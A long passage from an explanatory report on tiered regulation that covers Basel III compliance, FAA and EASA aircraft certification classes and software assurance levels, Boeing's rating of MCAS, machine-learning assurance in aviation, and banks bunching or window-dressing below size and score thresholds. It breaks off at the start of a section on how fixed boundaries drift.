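One explanation for compliance is market pressure. Investors may charge a bank more if they distrust its home country's rules, which would give governments a reason to adopt a recognised standard. If this pressure were strong everywhere, countries outside the Basel Committee should be adopting its standards too. *Leverage ratio unpopular among non-Basel countries* reports an older survey in which only 16 of 100 such jurisdictions had adopted the leverage ratio. Banks in many of these jurisdictions may borrow little abroad,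 so the survey is weaker evidence about pressure on members.

Concern for reputation fits the timing of China's corrections better, because a regulator that plans to comply eventually has no other obvious reason to finish just before its rules are graded. But this concern did not lead the EU to drop its exemptions, even after an unflattering public comparison with the United States.

Reciprocal access gives governments a more concrete reason to comply. A host country can refuse entry to a bank from a country with weak rules, or make it hold more capital locally. American rules, for example, require large foreign banks to certify that they meet home-country capital standards consistent with Basel's. European banks kept their American businesses after the EU received a low RCAP grade in 2014, so a low grade does not by itself bar a country's banks from foreign markets.

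Members also learn from the reviews. Assessors take what they have seen back to their own agencies, and the Committee can clarify any Basel standard that a review shows to be unclear. This learning can correct misunderstandings, but the EU's exemption from the derivatives standard was deliberate.

The members also write the standards themselves, by consensus. They are unlikely to agree to a standard they intend to reject, so some of the apparent compliance may only reflect what they were willing to do anyway.

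The final Basel III package, which the Committee completed between 2017 and 2020, is a harder test. It was due to start on January 1, 2023, but by the end of September 2026 only three quarters of members had published all the rules, according to the Basel Committee, and the full package was in force in 47%. The revised rules on credit risk and operational risk, such as losses from fraud or system failures, applied in about 85% of jurisdictions. Those on market risk, the risk of trading losses, applied in only a little over 40%, and had taken effect in just one more jurisdiction in the previous twelve months.

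Some members have delayed their rules while waiting to see what others do. Canada had moved early, but in February 2025 it indefinitely deferred further increases in its output floor. *Benchmarking Canadian Bank Capital Ratios to International Peers* (2026), from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, attributes the decision to uncertainty about when other jurisdictions would implement the package in full. Britain postponed its rules to January 2027 and the EU twice postponed its market risk rules, both citing uncertainty about other countries' plans, especially those of the United States.

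The US Basel III proposal of 2026 did little to settle the matter. It set no implementation date, which makes it hard for banks' risk departments to get money for the work, according to Bautzer and Wilkes (2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). It would also let banks in regulatory categories below that of the largest banks opt out of the operational risk charges, according to Clancy (2026, *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges*).

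These delays suggest that members comply only if their rivals do. A government that adopts the standards first may put its banks at a disadvantage, so a delay in one large market can spread to others. The Committee can do little except publish the results. On its website, it will list any member that has not issued all its final rules by January 1, 2028 as non-compliant until it does. Most members will probably avoid this, since nearly all have told their banks to apply the package by April 2027.

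## Aircraft certification classes and design assurance levels

Aircraft regulators, unlike the Basel Committee, can enforce their own rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both use two layers of tiers. Whole aircraft fall into classes by properties such as number of seats, weight and speed. Within an aircraft, each function gets a grade based on the worst effect of its failure, and the grade determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software behind it.

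### Classes of aeroplane

| US class | Main boundary | Who vouches for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sport | Up to four seats and a stall speed of up to 61 knots | The manufacturer, which declares that it meets industry standards accepted by the FAA |
| Small aeroplanes (Part 23) | Up to 19 passengers and 19,000 pounds | The FAA, through a type certificate |
| Transport aeroplanes (Part 25) | Larger aeroplanes, including nearly all airliners | The FAA, through a type certificate under stricter rules |

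Until 2017 the FAA divided small aeroplanes by weight and type of engine. *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced these divisions with four levels based on the number of passengers. Level 1 covers designs with at most one passenger, Level 2 two to six, Level 3 seven to nine and Level 4 ten to 19. Designs are also divided by speed, with the threshold at 250 knots. The number of passengers reflects the regulator's concerns more closely than weight does, and designers no longer risk a stricter class by adding the weight of a stronger cabin.

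The rewrite also replaced many design prescriptions with required results and left the methods to industry standards bodies. One standard lets makers of Level 1 and 2 aircraft use a simplified, mostly non-numerical safety assessment, according to Lectromec, an aircraft wiring company. AVweb's *FAA's GA Revitalization Rule Finalized* reported that the industry expected new designs to reach the market faster and more cheaply. But rules for new designs change the fleet slowly. The president of AOPA, the American pilots' association, welcomed the reform and asked for ways to modernise existing aircraft too.

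In July 2025 the FAA widened the light-sport class with its MOSAIC rule. The old class was limited to two seats and, for most aeroplanes, 1,320 pounds. The new rule removed the weight limit and allows aeroplanes up to four seats, according to DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025). AVweb's *MOSAIC Is Here* explains that a limit on stall speed replaced the weight limit. Stall speed is the slowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up, so it limits how slowly a pilot can land. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an aeroplane that hits the ground at 60 knots has 78% more energy per kilogram than one at 45.

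The new rules for pilots started in October 2025 and those for aircraft in July 2026. The FAA bases the relaxation on 20 years of safety data (both points are from its *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, 2025). It also hopes to make light-sport aircraft more attractive than types with even less oversight, such as home-built ones, according to its *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*. The looser rules could therefore make flying safer if they draw buyers away from home-built aircraft, or less safe if they draw buyers away from certified Part 23 aeroplanes.

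### From severity to probability

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out five classes of failure for large aeroplanes and how often each may occur. The last column gives the usual design assurance level (DAL) for the software.

| Severity | Worst effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
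| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

A single fault, however rare, must also never cause a catastrophic failure. The numbers are guidelines, and meeting them does not by itself satisfy the FAA if experience shows that the failure can happen.

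The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than that tenth, which is one accident per 10 million hours. Checking the sum of all the possible failures turned out to be impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

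1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

Neither the tenth nor the hundred was measured. The FAA has kept the resulting limit because aircraft built to it have proved acceptably safe in service, but it stresses that the limit is not a target accident rate. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total. A type of failure exactly at the limit, with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour, would have a 9% chance of happening during that time. If there were 100 such types of failure, the fleet would be expected to have about nine failures.

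### Why small aircraft get more room

The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) applies the same reasoning to light aeroplanes with a single piston engine, starting from a much worse safety record. In poor visibility, these aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours. Systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, and the FAA assumed ten possible catastrophic failures per aircraft instead of 100. The limit for each failure is therefore one per million flight hours.

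| Typical small aeroplane | Limit for a catastrophic failure | DAL of the main system |
|---|---|---|
| One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 1 million | C |
| Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 10 million | C |
| Over 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100 million | B |
| Commuter aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The required design assurance level depends partly on the aircraft's certification class, so the same fault can require Level A software in a commuter aeroplane and Level C in a two-seater. Across all assumed failures, the FAA tolerates about 100 times as much total risk from systems in the lightest class as from those in an airliner.

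One defence of looser tiers for small aircraft is that bad weather and pilot error cause most of the risk, so near-perfect electronics would save few lives. Another is that strict rules can keep useful equipment out of the cockpit because owners cannot afford it. The FAA made this argument in an older circular to justify the looser tiers.

The evidence for that second argument is mixed. In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, compared light aircraft that had electronic displays with similar aircraft that had traditional dials. The aircraft with electronic displays had fewer accidents overall but more fatal ones. Their owners made longer trips and flew more in cloud, so the displays may not have been the cause, but the NTSB did not find the expected gain in safety.

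An aircraft's use can override its size in determining which safety limit applies. EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to small electric aircraft that carry passengers over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

### One function, from hazard to level

In cloud, pilots depend on a display that shows whether the aircraft is level. For a new airliner, the manufacturer's engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. Before anyone has decided how to build the display, they ask what would happen if it went blank or showed the wrong angle. If one pilot's screen goes blank, the other pilot can fly. If both screens show the same wrong angle, the crew may follow them into the ground, which makes that failure catastrophic.

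The rating rules out feeding both screens from one sensor. Suppose the engineers choose two separate channels, each of which gives a wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. This calculation is valid only if nothing can disable both channels, so the engineers look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, a burst tyre or the same maintenance mistake on both sides.

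Designers also have to consider faults that nobody notices, such as the silent failure of a monitor that compares a system's two channels. The FAA accepts a hidden fault if its hourly rate multiplied by the hours between checks is no more than 1 in 1,000. A monitor that fails four times per million hours would need a check at least every 250 hours, or a way to report its own failure.

Until 2024, American rules allowed an aircraft in which one hidden fault plus one more failure could cause a catastrophe, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Advisers had already recommended common criteria in 2010, and EASA had adopted them in 2020.

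The last step is to assign the software a level. If both channels run the same program, a programming error can affect both at once, so the program gets Level A. Once the system is built, the engineers complete a system safety assessment, which uses analysis and tests to show that the design meets the targets. The manufacturer makes all of these classifications, but the FAA advises it to get the regulator's agreement early.

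### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will wear out by counting failures of similar valves. This method does not work for software, because a faulty program and all its copies make the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. The failure rate depends on how often that situation occurs, which nobody can estimate until the mistake is found. Testing cannot confirm a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours either, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

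Regulators require a disciplined way of working, known as development assurance. The standard for software is DO-178C, which an industry committee completed in 2011. It lists objectives for planning, writing, checking and testing code. Some objectives require independence, meaning that somebody other than the author does the check. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* relies on the European edition of the standard.

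| DAL | Objectives | With independence | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Each condition must be shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | 69 | 18 | Each decision must come out both ways |
| C | 62 | 5 | Each instruction must run |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

A program might start a landing procedure if the aircraft is below 50 feet and the wheels are down. Level C requires only one test, in which both conditions are true and the procedure starts. Level B requires a second test in which the procedure does not start. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the height condition false, and one with only the wheel condition false.

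The number of objectives increases most from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the developer mainly shows that the finished program meets its overall requirements. Level C adds detailed requirements for the parts of the program, and checks of the design and source code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but 12 more require independence.

It is hard to say why these duties are the right ones. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C for the FAA, but often found no stated reason why a set of objectives should be sufficient. The experts who wrote the standard agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on why, and least on why each belonged at a particular level.

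Holloway and Graydon also point out that DO-178C takes both the requirements and the level from a separate safety process. If that process gets the requirements wrong, a developer can satisfy every objective while correctly implementing flawed requirements. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent out false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers twice pitched the nose down, and more than 100 people were hurt. Investigators found that the designers had not allowed for spikes in that pattern.

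Airliners still have a very good safety record overall. US airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, while small private aircraft have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. Assurance levels probably explain part of this record, but airlines also have better-trained crews, stricter maintenance and air traffic control, and nobody has separated these effects.

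### How Boeing rated MCAS

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor activated a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS to make the MAX feel like the earlier planes. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

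Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous only in extreme manoeuvres. According to the NTSB's September 2019 report, Boeing based these ratings on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem at once, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if necessary, follow a procedure they knew by heart. Boeing's pilots tried this in a simulator, but with only the movement of the stabiliser simulated. A failed sensor would also have caused a shaking control column and several conflicting warnings, which the crews in both accidents had to deal with at the same time.

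Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but the company had some evidence to the contrary. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

MCAS originally worked only at high speed in a tight turn, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the tight-turn condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. Boeing reviewed the change and kept the rating. The function could reset and act again after the pilots corrected it. Two uncorrected activations would bring the stabiliser close to its limit, and on the Indonesian flight MCAS acted more than 20 times.

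A catastrophic rating would have forbidden a design that relied on one sensor. Even a hazardous rating in normal flight would have required a failure rate 100 times lower than a major rating does, which would be hard to meet with a single vane on the outside of the fuselage. The rating was the weak point because Boeing had underestimated the hazard, and all the later safety work was scaled to that estimate.

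### Who did the work for the regulator

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing about 1,500 people did such work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told the inspector general they had not known.

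The FAA delegates certification work partly to save money. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone in government.

But Boeing had strong reasons to keep MCAS looking unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training. The manuals for U.S. airlines did not describe MCAS.

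The FAA had a chance to correct the rating after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts once per event and cannot overpower the pilots.

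### What the law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot, and report later changes to it. The FAA may not delegate certain decisions about new or unusual features until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who put undue pressure on them face fines.

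The FAA's 2024 guidance implements part of the law. If a safety case relies on pilots, the manufacturer should verify that the warning appears, that crews will recognise it and that they can respond correctly in time. If crews cannot, the manufacturer should change the system. These checks target the mistake made with MCAS. However, the FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify pilot error. Once specialists judge a response reasonable, the analysis can treat it as certain, so its reliability depends heavily on who those specialists are and how realistic their tests were.

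The FAA has continued to delegate certification work. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, but in September 2025 it let the company resume in alternate weeks.

### Machine learning

DO-178C is hard to apply to a neural network. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. A network that recognises runways in camera images consists of millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The coverage tests also become nearly meaningless, because the code mostly multiplies and adds, so a single image may run every instruction whether or not the network recognises the runway.

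Under what EASA calls learning assurance, the developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, keeps separate data for testing and checks how the network behaves with unusual inputs. These duties still concern the development process, and the assurance level still depends on how severe a failure would be. EASA adds a second scale for how much authority the system has. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act largely on their own.

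In a 2024 concept paper, EASA expected limits on machine learning in items at DAL A or B. For now, it also ruled out assigning a machine-learning component a lower level on the grounds that other parts of the system would catch its mistakes. Engineers often justify lower levels this way in conventional systems.

To be 95% confident that a network errs less than once in 10,000 images, a developer needs to test it on about 30,000 independent images without an error. For an error rate below one in a billion, the developer needs about 3 billion images. Testing may therefore be enough for a function whose failure would be minor, but developers would need other evidence if failure would be catastrophic.

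EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In 2019, a joint American and European industry committee began work on a standard for developing machine-learning systems, which could serve the same purpose for those systems as DO-178C does for ordinary software.

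The FAA has moved more cautiously towards rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The FAA can assess the first kind as a fixed design, much like other software. A system that keeps learning may stop behaving like the one it approved, so the FAA would need a way to assure the system's safety throughout its service life.

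## How firms stay below a boundary

Boeing used its own judgement to classify MCAS and put it in too low a class. When a measured number decides the class, a firm that wants a lower class has to change the number, or at least the number it reports. The best evidence on this comes from banking, where regulators collect figures for firms on both sides of each boundary.

### Why a cliff makes firms hold back

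Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule for banks with more than $10 billion of assets costs each of them $8 million a year, and that every extra $1 billion of assets earns a bank $10 million a year. A bank that would otherwise grow to $10.5 billion gives up $5 million by stopping at $10 billion and saves $8 million, so it stops. A bank that would grow to $12 billion would give up $20 million, so it grows past $10 billion and pays. The break-even point is $10.8 billion, so if every bank did this calculation, none would have between $10 billion and $10.8 billion of assets.

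Besides staying small, a firm can split its holdings, which is why Canada adds up all of an operator's plutonium instead of looking at each container. It can also reclassify what it does. Under the NRC's new cost test for research reactors, for example, sales of research don't count towards the limits, so a university has a reason to describe paid work for industry as research. A firm can move business to a place or legal form that the regulator doesn't count, or shrink for a few days around the measurement date. A growing firm can also stay below the boundary until it merges with another, so that the combined firm is far enough above it to spread the fixed costs over a bigger business.

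Some of these responses reduce the hazard, but others only change what the firm reports. A bank that permanently sells its riskiest business has done what the regulator wanted, whereas one that closes positions on December 29 and reopens them on January 3 gets a lower capital requirement even though it is as dangerous as before for the rest of the year.

### How economists measure bunching

To measure bunching, economists need to know how many firms would sit just below the boundary if it did not exist. Nobody can observe that, so they estimate it. They sort firms into narrow size bands, set aside the bands near the boundary, fit a smooth curve to the rest and use the curve to predict the bands they set aside. Then they add up the differences:

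Excess below = sum of (observed − expected) over the bands just below the boundary

Gap above = sum of (expected − observed) over the bands just above it

The invented banks from the earlier example might look like this:

| Assets | Expected banks | Observed banks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8–9 billion | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| $9–10 billion | 16 | 28 | +12 |
| $10–11 billion | 15 | 3 | −12 |
| $11–12 billion | 14 | 14 | 0 |

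Of the 15 banks expected to have between $10 billion and $11 billion in assets, 12 have stayed below $10 billion. If the 15 would otherwise have been spread evenly across that range, the largest bank to hold back would have reached $10.8 billion. It gave up $0.8 billion of assets, worth $8 million a year, so the rule must cost it about that much. Researchers can therefore estimate a rule's cost from the sizes of banks, without asking the banks.

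The method uses a curve that assumes the number of firms would change smoothly with size if there were no boundary. It also assumes that nothing else happens at the same value. If managers like round numbers, or several rules start at the same line, the excess shows the combined effect. Widening the excluded range can also change the answer, because the curve is then fitted to firms further from the boundary.

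The pattern is less clear in real data than in the invented table. Deposits can push a bank over a threshold it meant to stay under, and careful banks leave a margin, so the excess of banks below the threshold spreads over a range of sizes. That excess need not match the gap above the threshold, because a firm that uses a merger to skip the sizes just above it adds to the gap but not to the excess. The 29 G-SIBs, spread over five buckets, are too few to fit a useful curve, so researchers have to track each bank's behavior over time.

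### American banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set $10 billion in assets as the threshold for several requirements on banks. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a cap on income from debit card payments and annual stress tests, in which a bank forecasts its losses in a bad economy and publishes the results. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), which is critical of such thresholds, adds that banks above $10 billion also came under the supervision of the new consumer protection bureau. A second threshold, at $50 billion, triggered stricter standards.

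According to Liberty Street Economics, banks bunched below $10 billion in assets, and some appeared to wait there until they could cross the threshold through a big merger. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks, so at least part of the response was a real change in lending.

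In *Watch What They Do*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao used the excess to estimate what the rules cost. In their statistical model, banks just above a line shrink to escape the rules, while much larger banks accept the cost. A later version put the cost at 0.41% of annual profits for the $10 billion line and 0.11% for the $50 billion line. For a bank with $50 billion of assets, the two together came to $4.16 million a year, or roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. This is substantial but well below banks' own estimates.

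Banks have a reason to overstate such costs, so evidence from their behaviour is valuable. But the method measures only what a rule costs the bank, not any benefit to depositors and taxpayers or any harm to borrowers if the bank lends less.

In 1995, regulators introduced separate evaluations for banks above and below $250 million in assets under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law meant to encourage lending in poorer neighbourhoods. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) found that banks near the threshold slowed their growth, especially in property and business loans. They also rejected more loan applications from low- and moderate-income areas, and other banks did not make up the difference, so the threshold reduced the kind of lending the law was meant to promote.

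In 2019, regulators replaced the single class of banks above $50 billion with four classes and added duties in smaller steps. Siedlarek and Wang, in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, compared the years 2016 to 2023 and found less bunching just below $50 billion under the new system. This decline is the best sign that the old threshold caused the bunching, since a preference for round numbers would not have faded in the same way.

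### What the largest banks do in December

G-SIBs can lower their scores by shrinking for a single day at year-end, because most of the score depends on that day's figures. Repos and derivatives are easy to reduce for the day. In a repo, a bank lends or borrows cash against securities for a short time, often overnight, so it can let the deal lapse and make a new one in January. Banks can also close or postpone derivatives. Regulators count these by notional amount, the sum on which the two sides calculate their payments, which is usually far larger than what either side could lose.

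*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. These banks held about 97% of the world's derivatives traded outside exchanges. The study compares 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a bucket boundary with the other 55, which were above one or further away. If the surcharge causes window dressing, the 15 banks should have done more of it than the others, but only after the surcharge took effect in 2016.

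Before 2016, both groups reported about 5% fewer derivatives at year end than in the neighbouring quarters. Afterwards, the year-end fall stayed about the same at the 55 banks, while at the other 15 it grew to more than 20% in 2019. After adjusting for size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate the extra fall at 8 percentage points. The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so the extra fall was roughly €30 trillion a year, or 5% of the world total and about half of the whole year-end decline.

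The €30 trillion figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The paper's printed formula for window dressing adds the fall from the third quarter to the rise in the next first quarter, then divides by the average of those two quarters. A bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 would score 20%, twice its actual fall. The formula is probably a misprint, because another note in the paper treats a score of −100% as a doubling of activity, which fits an ordinary percentage. If the calculations used the formula as printed, the figure would be about twice what it should be.

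The choice of the 15 banks may also have biased the result. Banks that are good at window dressing tend to finish just below a boundary, so the group may partly consist of the best at it. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because both groups behaved similarly before 2016. The difference between them was still around 5 percentage points in 2020 and 2021, but it was no longer statistically significant.

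The estimated effect for repos was larger, at 13 percentage points, but so imprecise that Naylor and colleagues treat it with caution. They also describe a smaller study that used daily data on six G-SIBs. In the last four days of the year, the three banks close to a boundary cut the repos that counted towards their scores but kept those that did not. The three further away kept both kinds. Six banks is a very small sample, but a fall in customer demand would not easily explain why only the repos that counted were cut.

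Pliszka and Schlam found a similar pattern over eight years in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*. G-SIBs cut certain exposures at year end and then rebuilt them, both about twice as strongly as other large international banks.

Window dressing affects capital requirements as well as markets. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13 banks had lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of the year-end fall, and that three of them avoided the G-SIB list. Because scores are shares of a total, banks that do not window-dress get higher scores than they should.

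The surcharge also seems to have caused some lasting change. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (2024), a Basel Committee working paper, concludes from a decade of data that G-SIBs adjusted their balance sheets broadly in line with the incentives. The gap between their scores and those of other banks narrowed slightly.

### The case that year-end declines have other causes

Three financial trade associations disputed the evidence. GFMA, IIF and ISDA's *Consultation response* argues that business slows in late December anyway. Investors reduce their risk when markets are thin, and trading in French and German government bonds also falls. Banks also use compression, in which several of them cancel offsetting contracts. This cuts notional amounts with little change in risk, and European rules require banks with many contracts to consider it twice a year.

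These causes are real and probably account for much of the 5% fall before 2016, but they do not explain why the fall grew only among banks just below a boundary. Compression also fits the pattern badly because cancelled contracts do not come back in January. The associations add that banks charge more at year end because their balance sheets are more expensive to use then, and that this drives customers away. The surcharge may be one reason for that expense.

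The critics are right that the result for repos is weak. Their complaint that the statistical model explains little of the variation in derivatives matters less, because the model can still identify the effect of one factor when many others change a bank's derivatives from year to year.

GFMA, IIF and ISDA also argue that scores are too hard to move, because a bank would have to cut its total exposures by €51 billion or its derivatives by €916 billion to lose one point. But €916 billion is a small share of the largest dealers' derivatives. The ten banks that cut most in the working paper held about €30 trillion each and reduced that by an average of 22%, which is about seven points by the associations' own figures. Losing seven points wouldn't help a bank in the middle of a bucket, but it could move a bank at 233 points into the bucket below and lower its capital requirement by half a percentage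 point.

### What became of the Basel consultation

The Basel Committee published the working paper in March 2024 with a proposal to replace year-end figures with averages over the year. It preferred daily averages but asked for views on month-end and quarter-end averages. Payments and other totals that already accumulate over the year would not change.

The choice of frequency matters a great deal. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of repos but cuts them to €80 billion for five days, either once a year or at the end of each quarter. It would report these amounts:

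| Method | One cut, at year end | A cut at every quarter end |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end figure | €80 billion | €80 billion |
| Average of four quarter ends | €95 billion | €80 billion |
| Average of 12 month ends | €98.3 billion | €93.3 billion |
| Daily average | €99.7 billion | €98.9 billion |

The trade associations wanted quarter-end averages. They said banks already produce and check these figures every quarter, while daily or monthly figures would need expensive new systems and might be less reliable. This is a fair point about assets with no market price, which nobody can value properly every day. But a bank could get around a quarter-end average by window-dressing at the end of every quarter instead of only at year-end.

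There is evidence that some banks cut back their activity around the dates on which they are measured. Regulators have calculated the leverage ratio from quarter-end figures in the EU and from daily averages in some other places. Naylor and colleagues cite research showing that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter ends significantly more than banks elsewhere.

The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing on October 16, two and a half years after the consultation began. Banks were originally meant to report both kinds of figure during 2026 and switch in 2027, so most of the intended trial year had passed before the rules were final. Members still have to write the amendments into their own rules. The Federal Reserve, which proposed using averages in March 2026, was preparing to complete its surcharge rule at the start of December, according to EconoTimes'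 *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

On the same day in October, the Committee opened a wider consultation on how it scores banks. Banks outside the main sample must currently publish their indicators if their exposures exceed €200 billion. Raising the threshold to €350 billion could spare 24 of them, or 60% of that group, this requirement, according to Walker (2026), *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*.

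### Evidence from the other systems

There seem to be no comparable estimates for aircraft, laboratories or nuclear material, though some aircraft designs cluster suggestively at regulatory limits. Several commuter aeroplanes, including the Beechcraft 1900 and the Twin Otter, carry up to 19 passengers, the most that Part 23 allows. But American airlines must also provide a flight attendant on aircraft with more than 19 seats, so certification may have had little to do with the choice. Designers of light-sport aircraft also had good reason to stay just under the old limit of 1,320 pounds, but nobody seems to have measured what they left out to do so.

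Bunching is clearer in reactor fuel. Research reactors that convert from highly enriched uranium typically use fuel enriched to 19.75%, just below the 20% boundary. Governments wanted this bunching because many of these reactors used to run on uranium enriched to about 90%, which is far more useful for a weapon. The boundary gave designers a target well below where they started, even though the difference between 19.75% and 20% hardly matters.

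A bunching study of toxin holdings would need data on laboratories just below the exempt amount, but those laboratories do not have to register, so the regulator has no list of them. The exemption applies separately to each principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a research group, so several groups in one building could each hold the full exempt amount. The limit applies at all times, so a laboratory cannot comply by reducing its stock only for a reporting date.

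Biosafety levels and software grades depend on judgement, so there is no numerical scale on which cases could bunch just below a boundary. Someone who wants a lower class has to argue for a milder judgement, and only another expert who reviews the case can detect that.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Averaging works against changes that last a few days, but not against a firm that stays small all year or permanently moves business to a place where it does not count. It is also slow to reflect growth, since a bank that doubles a risky business in December barely changes its average for the year. The Basel Committee considered using daily averages for some indicators and monthly averages for others, which would give banks a reason to concentrate their window dressing on the monthly ones.

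Scoring firms on several indicators makes it harder to stay below a boundary by changing one figure, but firms can look for the figure that lowers the score most per euro, such as Level 3 assets at a G-SIB. Regulators can instead put a firm in the higher class if it crosses any one of several thresholds. American rules do this for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets, which move up a class if, for example, they have $75 billion of short-term wholesale funding. A bank then cannot offset a high figure with a low one, but it has more thresholds to stay under.

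**A sliding scale** removes the sudden jump in requirements at a boundary. If the Basel surcharge rose evenly by half a percentage point over 100 points, a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another €50 million of capital for each point, so it would have little reason to work at losing any single point. However, a bank in the middle of a bucket, which gains nothing from window dressing today, could save €350 million of capital by losing seven points. A sliding scale therefore gives more firms an incentive to window-dress, though a weaker one, and works best together with averaging. It also suits capital requirements better than equipment requirements, because a laboratory cannot install part of an airlock. The closest substitute for equipment is a series of smaller steps, such as the American classes of 2019.

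**Anti-avoidance rules** let a regulator add related holdings together or ignore a transaction whose main purpose was to escape a duty. Adding holdings together is fairly simple when the regulator knows who owns what, but proving a transaction's purpose is much harder. A repo that ends on December 30 because the customer wanted its money back looks the same in the accounts as one that the bank refused to renew to stay below a threshold. Broad anti-avoidance rules also make it difficult for honest firms to predict which tier they will be in, which removes much of the advantage of having tiers.

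Supervisory override may already discourage some window dressing. Naylor and colleagues observed that banks expecting to finish just above a boundary shrank less than those expecting to finish just below it. They suggest that the banks above the boundary expect supervisors to move them back if they fall below it. But override seems to have done little to deter the banks just below the boundary, which shrank the most. It also requires officials who are willing to confront a large bank and can justify treating it differently from its rivals.

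## How boundaries are revised

A firm can also move up a tier without becoming more dangerous, because prices rise and economies grow while the boundary stays fixed.

### Why a fixed number drifts

If a regulated quantity x grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a boundary T after this many years:

Years to the boundary = ln(T ÷ x) ÷ ln(g)

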